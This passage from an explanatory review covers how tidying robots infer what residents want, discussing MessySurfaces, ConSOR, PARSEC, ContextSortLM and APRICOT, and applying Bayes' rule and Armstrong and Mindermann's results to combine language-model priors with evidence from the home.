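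The researchers also tried the system on a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. They arranged 11 objects on two surfaces. One resembled a child's play area, with a structure of large blocks, a partly built train set and a Lego model of an Italian sports car. The other held rubbish to sort and things to keep. The table shows the number of objects, out of 11, for which each version chose the right action, calculated from the accuracies Kwon and colleagues report.

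| Information for choosing an action | Person answers the questions | InstructBLIP answers the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Object names only | 8 | 7 |
| Relevant questions, no close-ups | 7 | 7 |
| Factual questions | 7 | 8 |
| Relevant questions, front view | 9 | 7 |
| Relevant questions, GPT-4's chosen angle | 10 | 8 |

A person who could look at the objects from every angle and choose the actions directly also got 10 right, so the system matched human performance when a person answered its questions. When InstructBLIP answered them, the system did no better than the version that asked factual questions, and got only one more object right than the version given only the objects' names. Each object is worth 9 percentage points in a test this small, so even the larger gaps could easily change with a different set of objects.

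The test was also easier than tidying a real desk. Kwon and colleagues chose objects for which they thought the right action was unambiguous, entered every object's position by hand, and defined the robot's camera angles and grasps separately for each one. In one illustrated run, GPT-4 correctly decided to get rid of a half-eaten banana but misapplied the household's waste rules by sending it to the recycling bin.

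### When people disagree about the answer

Even a person who could see every angle fell well short of a perfect score on MessySurfaces. The researchers suspect that some objects have no clearly best action, because the annotators agreed with each other only 67% of the time. If that means about two thirds of them typically chose the majority's answer, another person with a perfect view would also be expected to score only about two thirds. The perfect robot in *Housekeep* had a similar limit on its score because the annotators there disagreed too.

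People can disagree about an object's condition or about what should be done about it. Dust on a keyboard can cause both kinds of disagreement. One person may not consider the keyboard dirty, while another notices the dust but doesn't mind it. A sharper photograph might show how much dust there is, but people would still have to decide how much is acceptable.

Kwon and colleagues examined nine questions that their system and the person had answered incorrectly in the same way. They asked a participant whether a missing preference could explain each error and, if so, which one. The participant said yes for eight. The researchers used one of these questions to adjust the prompt and added the stated preferences to the other seven. They report an 86% improvement in accuracy, which corresponds to six of the seven questions.

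This is good evidence that GPT-4 could follow a preference once somebody had stated it, but much weaker evidence about how to discover one. The participant was explaining a disagreement between known answers, so the stated preferences favoured the majority's choice. The participant explained that some dust is acceptable on a game controller, but for two keyboards and a mouse the explanation was that objects should show no sign of dirt. Few households would hold both views, and GPT-4 could not have predicted from general knowledge which one applied to which object.

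On such questions, a robot that follows the majority will displease some households, even if it perceives the scene accurately. The text prior might still be useful if it showed both the most common answer and how much people disagreed. A robot could then act on its own when nearly everyone agreed, and otherwise leave the object alone or ask the resident.

The benchmark's accuracy score, like the F1 score in *Housekeep*, counts every kind of mistake equally. In five of the nine cases, the system chose to do more than the majority wanted. It would have washed a cup that most annotators considered clean, trimmed a candle's wick, and flattened crumpled papers or trimmed their torn edges. In three others, it would have left a keyboard or mouse that the majority wanted cleaned. In the last, it chose to turn on a lamp if needed, when most annotators wanted the lamp set upright.

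Trimming the edge off a document does more harm than leaving a keyboard dusty, because the cut can't be undone and the keyboard can be cleaned the next day. The researchers selected these cases because the person and the system had made the same mistake, so the full set may have a different balance of errors. But a robot could become more accurate on such a benchmark while doing more damage, if it cleaned more dirty keyboards and also trimmed a few more papers.

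### Selecting a norm or inferring an intention

Kwon and colleagues' system uses the state of the desk to choose which general norm applies. A partly eaten apple should go in the bin and a whole one should stay, so the robot checks for bites. It doesn't use information about how the apple got there or what its owner was planning, so it would treat an apple in the same condition the same way in any home. Shah and colleagues' algorithm instead used the state of a room to infer the preferences of the person who had probably produced it.

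The two methods would probably lead to the same action for the Lego car. It took hours to build, which is evidence that somebody cares about it, and a general norm is to leave finished models on display. That norm may well exist because people recognise the effort. A robot that has learned the norm from text can apply it without a model of how Lego cars get built.

An object's usual purpose can also conflict with the use somebody has given it. One of the paper's sample questions is about a scrunchie, a fabric hair tie, on a desk. In one of the five conditions the language model listed, the scrunchie holds a bundle of cables together. The action it wrote for this condition is to remove the scrunchie, coil it neatly and put it in a designated area. That fits what a scrunchie is usually for, but somebody probably put it around the cables to keep them tidy, and removing it would make the desk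 messier.

A better language model might avoid this mistake, since people often write about reusing household objects. The mistake still shows that a system can identify an object's condition without working out why it is in that condition. Bayesian inference could treat the photograph as evidence of what this resident wanted and weigh it against the general norm, but the system doesn't do this.

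It also makes little use of the rest of the home. In the sample prompt for choosing an action, the notes contain only answers about the object in question. A shelf with six finished Lego models and one gap would be strong evidence about where the seventh belongs, but a close-up of the seventh would not show the shelf. The partly built train set is harder, because a photograph can show that it is unfinished but not whether the child is coming back to it.

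### What newer models change

GPT-4 and InstructBLIP are old models, and InstructBLIP's low accuracy is weak evidence about current systems. But vision-language models still had difficulty recognising an object's condition after they had become good at recognising the object itself. *STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) tested eight models on 404 pairs of similar pictures, such as a slightly open door and a fully open one. Each model had to match both pictures with descriptions, match both descriptions with pictures, and identify what had changed.

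A model earned credit for a pair only if it got all five answers right. Guessing would achieve this about 1.6% of the time, and most open-weight models did no better, though many did well on the individual tasks. The strict score is useful for a tidying robot because it exposes inconsistency. If a model calls a cup stained in one test and then picks the clean cup when asked to find the stained one, there is little reason to trust either answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher, and Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model, reached a similar level after training on descriptions of object states, so some of the weakness came from a lack of suitable training data.

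More recent models score close to the maximum on several standard image tests. But *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports a large gap between leading models and people on 17 tasks that require going back to an image to check and revise an idea. Giving the models more time to reason barely narrowed the gap, and letting them use tools didn't close it. These tasks don't involve tidying, but Kwon and colleagues' system depends on the same ability to return to an object with a more specific question.

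Choosing that question is a separate difficulty. In *When Seeing Is not Enough* (2025), large models were more than 90% accurate at identifying a picture when given a full description of it. When they had to gather the information themselves, they could still fail by asking the wrong questions. A household robot would face this problem with the papers on the table. Its model might handle them correctly if told they were an unfinished tax return, but never ask whether they were.

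Newer systems have made more progress with choosing camera angles. Kwon and colleagues acknowledged that five fixed angles would sometimes be too few, and that their robot couldn't open a box or move clutter to see behind it. *I-Perceive* (2026) describes a model that takes a request in words and images of a room, then predicts where a camera should be and which way it should point to satisfy the request. *Toward Ambulatory Vision* (2025) trains a model to recognise when its current view is insufficient and move to a better one. With either method, a robot could seek a useful view of the bag on the desk instead of choosing from five standard photographs.

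Moving the camera can also cause side effects. *Look Before You Act* (2026) presents a system that plans a path of 30 camera positions from the instruction, a colour image and the measured distances to objects, so that the robot looks around before it handles anything. The system does not guarantee that the arm will avoid collisions along the path, so the robot could knock over a vase while moving the camera to inspect it.

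The robot also needs to check what its actions have done. Kwon and colleagues' robot carried out each sequence of movements without checking the result along the way. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a system that takes new camera readings before each decision and judges after every manipulation whether it succeeded, so the robot can retry if it failed. By the paper's formula, a robot that succeeds at each step 85% of the time would finish a ten-step task only about 20% of the time without retries. With up to five attempts per step and a judge that is right 90% of the time, it would finish about 82% of the time.

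The formula assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. This is reasonable when a gripper misses a can, but not when the robot drops the Lego car and it breaks into bricks.

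## Reading a half-arranged shelf: the closest comparison so far

The items already on a shelf are evidence of where a new item belongs. A visitor who helps put away the shopping will probably look for the cereal before choosing a place for the oatmeal, even if they keep the two apart in their own kitchen. Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova (2023) argue in *ConSOR* that most homes are already partly arranged, so a robot can often finish arranging them without anyone describing the result they want.

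### ConSOR: inferring the scheme from the shelf

The program, ConSOR, receives the name of each object and its container. The objects still to be put away are on a table. ConSOR receives no pictures, so it doesn't take colour or condition into account.

Each name comes with a list of numbers from ConceptNet Numberbatch, an existing resource that gives related words similar lists. This gives ConSOR some general knowledge of which objects are alike, though not from a language model. A neural network converts these lists into new ones that also depend on the rest of the scene. In training, Ramachandruni and colleagues adjusted the network so that objects sharing a container in the finished arrangement had similar new lists and objects in different containers did not. To place an object, the program averages the new lists of the objects already in each container, then picks the container whose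 average is closest to the object's own new list.

Because the lists depend on the scene, ConSOR can treat the same two objects as alike in one room and unlike in another. The researchers generated their scenes from four schemes:

- Class: objects with related meanings go together, according to WordNet.
- Utility: objects from similar product categories at the retailer Walmart go together.
- Affordance: objects that people can use in similar ways go together, so a spoon may go apart from the pots and bowls.
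- One of everything: each container gets one object of every kind, as when someone packs gift bags.

For each scheme, they generated 1,980 finished scenes for training and 110 for testing, and removed objects one after another to make half-arranged versions. The training data did not name the schemes. For comparison, they tested an earlier program that learns which pairs of objects people group together, and the language model GPT-3. The earlier program was given the scheme to follow. GPT-3 received a description of the half-arranged scene and one unlabelled example of each scheme. The table shows how often each method got a whole scene right.

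| Scheme | ConSOR (%) | Pairwise grouping, scheme given (%) | GPT-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 99 | 89 | 36 |
| Utility | 99 | 93 | 41 |
| Affordance | 98 | 90 | 40 |
| One of everything | 100 | 0 | 4 |

With ten kinds of object that were missing from the training data, ConSOR still got 91% to 100% of scenes right, depending on the scheme, and GPT-3 got 3% to 61%.

One of GPT-3's mistakes suggests that it grouped similar objects together, as people usually do, even when the scene showed a different pattern. Two containers each held a lettuce, a spoon and a wine bottle. A third held a lettuce, a spoon, a plate and a pot, and the fourth was empty. The pattern was one of each object in every container, but GPT-3 put all six remaining plates and pots in the empty one.

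Ramachandruni and colleagues conclude that GPT-3's general common sense was not enough to reproduce a specific scheme. This is fair, but the comparison favoured ConSOR. It had trained on 7,920 scenes from the same four schemes used to generate the tests, so it only had to recognise which of them a scene followed, while GPT-3 had four examples. The scoring was also strict. When GPT-3 failed at one of the first three schemes, it had misplaced only about three objects on average.

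ConSOR also needs information on which objects someone has already put where they belong. The researchers point out that this is easy to determine with a bag of new groceries and much harder with things lying around a living room.

### PARSEC: real people and two kinds of evidence

Few people sort their belongings by a published list of product categories. *PARSEC* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) replaced the generated schemes with arrangements made by real people, the collection on which TidyBot did poorly.

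The researchers hired 75 online workers and dropped three who failed attention checks. Each of the other 72 arranged six sets of objects in one environment, which produced 432 arrangements of 93 kinds of object. The 15 environments were all versions of a kitchen pantry, a bathroom cabinet, a bedroom dresser, a fridge or a display shelf. The researchers then derived 110,000 examples by taking one arrangement as the target and removing some of its objects for a program to put back. That is about 250 examples per arrangement, so despite its size the dataset contains the preferences of only 72 people.

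A program can use two kinds of evidence about each person. Their other five arrangements show how they placed different objects on the same shelves, and the objects still in place show how they are arranging the shelves this time.

Placing an object correctly can require both the past arrangements and the current one, because they provide different information. In one example, the user had kept peanut butter on several surfaces, so the past arrangements alone did not determine where it should go. But they also showed that this person kept sandwich ingredients and snacks together, and the current arrangement had bread on the bottom-left shelf, so the right place was next to the bread.

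### How ContextSortLM combines them

Ramachandruni and Chernova built a program called ContextSortLM to use both. It extends TidyBot's method of having a language model summarise examples as a rule, and works in four steps:

1. It rewrites every arrangement as lines of code, each of which picks up an object and places it on a surface.
2. It prompts the language model to write a separate rule for each past arrangement.
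3. It prompts the model again to merge these rules into one structured summary, which names the actual surfaces and can list several acceptable places for the same kind of object.
4. It gives the model the summary, the current arrangement and a list of the objects to place, and the model completes the code.

Unlike TidyBot's rules, the structured summary can allow for someone who is happy with either of two shelves. If a person's mugs were on the left shelf in three arrangements and on the right in two, the summary can keep both options. If today's mugs are on the right, the model can then put the next one there.

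The researchers compared ContextSortLM with a simpler program, APRICOT-NonInteractive, which writes a single description of the person's preferences from all five past arrangements. They adapted the simpler program from a baseline in *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024), whose full system could also ask questions.

APRICOT was designed for cases where several preferences fit the same examples. From two demonstrations of someone filling a fridge, its language model proposes five preferences that could explain both. The program treats them as equally likely at first and generates yes-or-no questions about the differences between them. It then asks the question with the highest expected information gain:

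gain(q) = H[P(θ)] − E(H[P(θ | q, answer)])

Here θ is the person's preference and H is entropy, which measures the program's uncertainty. The second term is the expected uncertainty after the person answers. With five equally likely preferences, a question that reliably separates two of them from the other three gains 0.97 bits, while one that singles out one preference gains 0.72. The program stops asking once it has a plan that would work nearly as well as the best available plan under the preferences that remain likely. It does not have to identify the true preference if the groceries would go in the same places under all of them.

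Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 cases, with another language model playing the user. APRICOT inferred a preference equivalent to the true one in 58.0% of cases and asked 2.15 questions on average. The baseline that asked no questions succeeded in 35.0% of cases. A program that let a language model run the questioning by itself succeeded in only 39.0%, though it asked between seven and eight questions per case. Most of APRICOT's benefit therefore came from choosing good questions.

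The full system also uses more basic information from the home, such as how much room a shelf has. In one test, the preference called for a red bell pepper and a pineapple to go on the bottom shelf, but they didn't both fit. The program checked its plan against a three-dimensional model of the fridge and moved the pepper to the top shelf. It needed the model because general knowledge about vegetables can't show whether a particular shelf has room.

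The version in PARSEC could not ask questions, so its results are not a test of APRICOT as Wang and colleagues designed it.

### How accurately each method placed the objects

Ramachandruni and Chernova used three measures. Placement accuracy is the share of the objects to be placed that the program put where the user had put them. Scene edit distance is the number of objects someone would have to move to reproduce the user's arrangement exactly. The number of incorrectly grouped objects is similar but ignores which surface each group is on. If a person keeps mugs on the left shelf and bowls on the right, and a program swaps them, every object counts towards the scene edit distance but none counts as incorrectly grouped.

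The table shows placement accuracy. ConSOR was trained on other people's arrangements from the dataset, so the researchers tested it both in environments from its training and in a category of environment that its training did not include. The language-model programs had no such training, and each has the same score in both tests.

| Method | Evidence used | Identical shelves in a column | Identical shelves in a grid | Different kinds of surface | Average |
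|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Past and current arrangements | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| APRICOT-NonInteractive | Past and current arrangements | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| TidyBot-Random | One past arrangement | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| ConSOR, known environments | Current arrangement | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| ConSOR, new category | Current arrangement | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

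This reverses the result of two years earlier. ConSOR had completed almost every generated scene perfectly, but with real people it got barely a third of the individual objects right, and programs built on a language model did better. Its training in the first study had included only a few clear-cut schemes, which real people's shelves do not follow. It also has no information about what a surface is for, which may be why it did worst in new environments that combined different kinds of surface.

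The averages are somewhat unfair to ConSOR because they include shelves that were empty at the start, where it has no evidence. On crowded shelves, with eight or twelve objects already in place, ConSOR and TidyBot-Random had about the same scene edit distance. Ramachandruni and Chernova take this to mean that the current arrangement can be as informative as a past one. They are probably right, but the scores would tend to converge anyway, because a crowded shelf leaves fewer objects to place and so less room for the methods to differ in how many mistakes they make.

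ContextSortLM had the lowest average scene edit distance on both sparse and crowded shelves. The researchers attribute this to its use of both past arrangements and the current one, but it also differs from TidyBot-Random in learning from five past arrangements instead of one. It did better even when the shelf was empty and the current arrangement could not have helped, so at least part of its advantage must come from making better use of past arrangements.

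Having both kinds of evidence was not enough either. An older program that used both, but had no information about what the objects were, scored 0.23, the lowest result in the comparison. It had little training data for each environment, so its low score may be due more to the lack of data than to the evidence.

On sparsely filled shelves, all the methods were better at grouping objects than at choosing the right surface for each group. Ramachandruni and Chernova suggest that the methods could draw on general knowledge about which objects are similar, since people largely agree on this. General knowledge is less help in deciding which of two identical shelves should hold the mugs. But some users used the two shelves interchangeably. Placement accuracy still counts the other shelf as a mistake, so it makes the methods look somewhat worse than they would seem to those users.

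### What other people thought of the results

To check these scores against human judgement, Ramachandruni and Chernova recruited 108 raters. Each looked at a user's past arrangements, wrote a summary of them, and compared four programs' attempts to complete a new one. The raters ranked the four attempts and could also say that an attempt matched the user's preferences perfectly.

When the shelves were identical, people approved of APRICOT-NonInteractive slightly more often than ContextSortLM (45.2% to 40.5% for shelves in a column, 43.2% to 37.8% for shelves in a grid). When the surfaces differed, they approved of ContextSortLM 60.7% of the time and APRICOT-NonInteractive only 7.1%, although the gap in placement accuracy was just 0.65 to 0.56. The researchers think APRICOT-NonInteractive put too many similar objects together, which matters more when each surface has its own purpose. All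 misplaced objects count equally toward an accuracy score, but people apparently notice mistakes of this kind.

The rankings showed few statistically significant differences. Raters tolerated most variations but objected when a program put irrelevant objects in easy-to-reach places, such as the bottom shelf of a cabinet, or in places with a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer of a fridge. A program that followed shared norms, such as keeping the vegetable drawer for vegetables, could probably avoid many of these errors.

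For identical shelves in a grid, 27.0% of raters found that none of the four attempts matched the user's preferences. Some of them wrote that the preferences themselves were unclear. This was probably only about ten people, since the raters were divided among three types of environment. The raters were also not the users. Like the programs, they were inferring a stranger's habits from a few examples, and a user might have rejected an arrangement that looked reasonable to the raters.

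### What the comparison leaves open

PARSEC is the closest comparison so far between a language model's common sense and evidence from the home, but it doesn't compare the two directly, because every language model in it also received at least one of the user's own arrangements. On TidyBot's benchmark, by contrast, Wu and colleagues had a model place objects using common sense alone. A cleaner experiment would test the same model with no evidence from the home, with only the user's past arrangements, with only the current one, and with both.

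Ramachandruni and Chernova nevertheless see the strong results of the language-model programs as evidence that pre-trained common sense is important. This is plausible because those programs beat several that had trained on the dataset. But a later result on the same benchmark weakens the argument. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* describes a small model that learns from one person's five past arrangements and has no knowledge from text. In training, it repeatedly removes a few objects from those arrangements and learns to put them back. It then places new objects according to which surface this person has used for them and what is on each surface now. It averaged 0.59, the same as ContextSortLM.

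A robot that has seen someone arrange the same furniture five times may do about as well without a language model as with one from 2023. But the small model learns what each object is only from where this person has put it, so it has little basis for placing an object that appears in none of their past arrangements. A language model can still infer that oatmeal is a breakfast food. The average scores do not show how much of the benchmark depends on this ability.

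The same researchers also combined the two, using GPT-4 only when the small model's best two options were nearly tied, which happened for about 23% of the objects. This raised the average to 0.61. The improvement is small, and the researchers chose the cutoff by comparing settings on fixed predictions, which may have inflated the result. Still, it suggests that the text prior helps with some decisions that the user's own arrangements don't settle.

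The current arrangement is also narrower evidence than the state of the environment in Shah and colleagues' work. PARSEC's programs receive the names of the objects and the surfaces they are on. They don't simulate what the person might have done to produce the arrangement or consider how much effort it took. A jar could be at the front of a shelf because its owner wants it within reach or because they used it last, and a list of positions doesn't distinguish the two. The list also omits the objects' condition, so an opened packet looks the same as a full one.

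Frequency of use is missing for a similar reason. Fashae and colleagues cite ConSOR and ContextSortLM as systems that rely on which objects belong together, only one of the four reasons for placement in their study. Ramachandruni and Chernova themselves recommend adding information about how people use objects and where the surfaces are.

All three language-model programs in PARSEC used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and the 2026 study reused the original predictions. A current model might merge the five rules more accurately or detect more often when a rule conflicts with the shelf's arrangement.

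### A full shelf and a mug in the fridge

ContextSortLM's errors varied widely on crowded shelves. Ramachandruni and Chernova explain that it relied too much on its summary of the past, so it sometimes put dissimilar objects together. Suppose drinks go on the top shelf according to the summary, but today that shelf is full of baking ingredients and the drinks are in the door. A person would probably put the next bottle in the door. The program may follow the summary, because the last prompt presents the summary as the user's preference and the current arrangement only as lines of code.

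The summary also leaves out how consistently each preference held. A preference that held in all five arrangements deserves more weight than one that held in three, but the summary may turn both into the same sort of rule. The researchers suggest using a language model to clean up the record of past arrangements and a trained program like ConSOR to settle conflicts between that record and the current shelf.

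The other failure they report concerns objects that were in an odd place in one of the past arrangements, such as a coffee mug in the fridge. ContextSortLM may treat this accident as a preference. It can list several acceptable places for an object, which is useful when someone uses two shelves but probably makes this problem worse, because the fridge can become another place for mugs.

General knowledge could help here, since mugs rarely belong in a fridge. But a program that discarded everything unusual would also discard the habits that most need learning, such as keeping beer mugs cold. Counting would help to separate habits from accidents. If a mug ends up in the fridge by accident in 2% of arrangements, and the accidents are independent, it will happen in exactly one of five arrangements about 9% of the time, and in all five about three times in a billion.

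Mistakes in the current arrangement seem to do less harm. The 2026 study put some objects on the wrong surfaces in computer-generated rooms and tested ContextSortLM with a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B. When two of ten objects were misplaced, its accuracy fell from 24.3% to 22.9%. With one of five misplaced, it rose slightly, from 25.1% to 25.4%, which is probably noise. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a program that is usually wrong has less accuracy to lose.

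In both studies by Ramachandruni and colleagues, the robot only places objects that are waiting to be put away. It leaves everything already on the shelves where it is, including a mug left in the fridge by mistake.

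## Combining the text prior with evidence from the home

Before a robot takes a mug out of the fridge, it needs to judge whether the resident wants the mug left there. Few people keep mugs in a fridge, which is a reason to move it, but two other chilled mugs beside it would be a reason to leave it. The robot can weigh these reasons using Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence.

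### Bayes' rule for one object

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.05 is the same as odds of 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. If W stands for "the resident wants this object left here", then:

odds of W given the evidence = prior odds of W × P(evidence | W) / P(evidence | not W)

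The text prior supplies the prior odds. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be if the resident wanted the object there with how probable it would be if they didn't. A ratio above 1 favours leaving the object, one below 1 favours moving it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Shah and colleagues obtain likelihoods of this kind by adding up the probabilities of every past that could have produced the room. With the point values used earlier for Alice, an intact vase on her route has a likelihood ratio of about 377 after five crossings, while one far out of her way has a ratio of almost exactly 1. A robot in a real home can't list every past, so it would have to estimate the two probabilities more roughly.

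The robot also needs to know how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that moving an object the resident wanted there costs 10, and leaving one they didn't want there costs 1. These costs are invented. If p is the probability of W, the expected costs are:

moving: 10 × p

leaving: 1 × (1 − p)

Leaving an object has the lower expected penalty when 1 − p is less than 10p, which means when p is above 1/11, or about 0.09. The robot should therefore leave the object alone unless it is about 91% sure that the resident doesn't want it there. The threshold depends on the object. If moving a stack of sorted papers by mistake is 100 times as bad as leaving it by mistake, the robot should leave the stack whenever p exceeds 1/101. For a cup that anyone can put back in seconds, the two mistakes might be equally bad, which makes the threshold 1/2. A robot that can also ask the resident must also consider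 the penalty for asking, as in the three-way decisions of *CATWAY* (2026).

### Three objects

The table applies the rule to three objects, using the threshold of 1/11. All the priors and ratios are invented.

| Object | Prior probability of W | Likelihood ratio | Probability given the evidence | Decision from the prior alone | Decision from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoes on a fitted tray on a kitchen windowsill | 0.05 | 30 | 0.61 | Move | Leave |
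| Vase where nobody ever walks | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | Leave | Leave |
| Old pizza box on the floor | 0.01 | 3 | 0.03 | Move | Move |

Very few people want running shoes on a kitchen windowsill, so the prior is low. But these shoes are on a tray that somebody has cut to fit the sill. If the resident wants the shoes there, the chance of finding such a tray might be 0.6. If they don't, it might be 0.02, since the tray could have been for plants. The ratio is 0.6/0.02 = 30, which raises the odds from 1/19 to about 1.6, and the probability from 0.05 to 0.61. The ratio can be a rough estimate, because any value above 1.9 would be enough for the robot to leave the shoes alone.

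The vase's survival is no evidence either way, so the prior decides. This is also what happened in Shah and colleagues' experiment, although their prior contained no common sense. Their algorithm finds the weights θ that maximise

ln p(s₀ | θ) + ln p(θ)

where the first term measures how well the weights explain the room and the second is the prior. With a bell-shaped prior centred on μ with width σ, the second term pulls each weight towards μ with a force of (μ − θ)/σ². If the room contains no evidence about a weight, nothing opposes that pull and the weight settles at μ. Shah and colleagues set μ to zero, which for a broken vase means that Alice doesn't care, and the robot broke the vase. With a negative μ from a language model, it would probably have gone round.

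This would be a small change to the program, because Shah and colleagues' method can include any prior whose slope it can calculate. Choosing μ is harder. In Wang's experiments, GPT-3.5 scored a broken vase at -3, but on a scale where reaching the exit earned 100 points, so someone would have to convert the number. The width σ could reflect how much people disagree.

The ratio is also close to 1 for anything people want but have done nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. In a home, an example might be the daylight that reaches a desk. Lindner and Shah accept that the state of the environment cannot completely replace human supervision, but they expect it to reduce how much supervision a robot needs.

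The pizza box has been on the floor for several days. The chance of it still being there might be 0.6 if the resident wanted it there, and 0.2 if they didn't, because people put off taking out the rubbish. The evidence therefore favours leaving the box by a ratio of 3, but the ratio would have to exceed 9.9 to outweigh the prior, which reflects the view of almost everyone that old pizza boxes should be thrown away.

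### Counting the same evidence twice

The calculation for the shoes works only if the prior leaves out the tray. A language model can give such a prior if its prompt mentions only running shoes on a kitchen windowsill, but a vision-language model given a photograph of the sill cannot, because the photograph shows the tray. If the vision-language model weighs the tray correctly, its answer is 0.61, which is a posterior, meaning a belief that already takes the evidence into account. If a program treated this answer as a prior and multiplied the odds by 30 again, it would get odds of 47 to 1, or a probability of about 0.98.

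The robot leaves the shoes alone in both cases, but at 0.98 it would have no reason to check with the resident. Double counting can also change the decision. If the ratio for the pizza box were 3.2, counting it once would give a probability of 0.03, and the robot would move the box. Counting it twice would give 0.094, just above the threshold, and the robot would leave the box on the floor.

Several programs in earlier sections produce posteriors in this sense. ContextSortLM, built by Ramachandruni and Chernova, gives a language model both the user's past arrangements and the current contents of the shelf, so its output already reflects both and shouldn't be multiplied by a likelihood ratio for either. The *Housekeep* baseline receives only the names of the object, room and receptacle, so its scores are closer to a prior.

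A purely written prompt can contain evidence too. *BALAR* (2026) describes a program that reasons about problems such as murder cases by asking questions. A language model reads the case background and labels each hypothesis likely, neutral or unlikely, and these labels set the program's starting odds. This is a sensible place to start if later updates use only new answers, because scoring the background again would count the same evidence twice.

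A robot can avoid counting the photograph twice by withholding it from the model that supplies the prior. Alternatively, it can treat the vision-language model's answer as a posterior and add only evidence that the model hasn't received, such as a record that the shoes return to the tray after every run.

When two sources of evidence overlap, the second should count only for what it adds to the first. *QuickLAP* (2025) does this with two kinds of feedback, a person's physical correction of a robot's path and what the person says about it. Leaving out the robot's original path, which is a given throughout, its rule is:

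P(θ | correction, words) ∝ P(correction | θ) × P(words | correction, θ) × P(θ)

Here θ is the person's preferences. The middle factor is the probability of the words given both the preferences and the correction, so words that only repeat the correction add little. In the windowsill example, the robot would similarly estimate how much a neat pair of shoes adds to what it has already inferred from the tray.

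A robot can also mistake the result of its own action for evidence of what the resident wants. Suppose it puts a laptop on the sofa and finds it there the next morning. The resident may want it there, or may not have bothered to move it back. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) uses a language model to play a resident who tries to save effort and so may leave an object where the robot put it. If real residents behave like this, the laptop is about as likely to stay on the sofa whether or not they want it there. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and a robot that used a higher one would become too confident in its own guess.

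### What behaviour alone cannot establish

The figures of 0.6 and 0.02 for the tray depend on the assumption that people mostly arrange their homes to suit what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that inferring preferences from behavior requires some assumption of this kind.

They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. If π is what the person would do in every situation, then p(R) = π. Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because the planner could produce π whatever the reward function is.

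Alice's walk around the vase could mean that she values it and acts sensibly. It could also mean that she wants it broken and always does the opposite of what would satisfy her, or that she wants nothing and walks that way by habit. Watching her longer doesn't help, since the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of what she would do in every situation.

This affects the likelihood directly. In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation,

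P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. The left side has no value until someone decides how probable each planner is. Suppose the robot thought the resident was equally likely to put things where they wanted them and where they didn't. The chance of finding the tray if they wanted the shoes there would be the average of 0.6 and 0.02, which is 0.31. It would be 0.31 if they didn't want them there too, so the ratio would fall from 30 to 1. If the robot gave the perverse resident only a 1% chance, the ratio would still be about 23. So a rough assumption is good enough here, but the robot can't do without one.

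Scientists normally choose the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe an explanation, and find that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem. Reversing both the planner and the reward function produces the same behaviour and makes the program hardly any longer. They also conjecture that a reasonable account of a person is more complex than some of the absurd ones, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. They support this conjecture mainly with qualitative arguments, and the result about reversal doesn't depend on it.

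*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the situation to two versions of general relativity that make identical predictions. No evidence can change their relative probability, but a physicist can use either one. For a robot, the choice between hypotheses about preferences matters, because a robot that believed Alice wanted the vase broken might break it for her.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

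The assumptions also have to be accurate. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always leads to an incorrect reward function. Its method learns how behaviour relates to reward from examples of behaviour paired with the true reward function. In simulated robot tasks, the method worked well even with very poor demonstrations, but the training examples must come from the same kind of behaviour as the program will meet later. For tidying, the equivalent examples would be photographs of many homes in which the residents had marked every object they wanted left in place.

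### Language models as a source of the missing assumptions

Armstrong later proposed language models as another source in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, a post online by February 2023. Human writing is full of accounts of what people did and why. He argues that a language model trained on it has absorbed people's normative assumptions and can use them to infer a person's goal from a description of their behaviour.

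Armstrong was partly answering the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who had doubted that the impossibility result mattered in practice. Russell's example was a game that the chess champion Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Russell thought it would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov was trying to lose and failed. Armstrong agreed, but said that he had tried to lose at chess to his young daughter and sometimes failed, because she missed the chances he gave her. The reasonable explanation depends on context that the moves don't contain.

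Armstrong tested GPT-3 with two versions of a story in which Kasparov makes a weak queen move. When Kasparov was playing Deep Blue for $700,000, GPT-3 answered that he definitely wanted to win, but when he was playing his daughter, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

These answers are sensible but weak evidence, because the second prompt supplied most of the answer by stating that Kasparov was trying to encourage his daughter. A reader who tried the same prompts got similar results from text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 with extra training on human feedback. The original GPT-3 gave the reader a wide range of unhelpful answers. Some of the useful assumptions may therefore have come from the extra training, or at least needed it to appear reliably.

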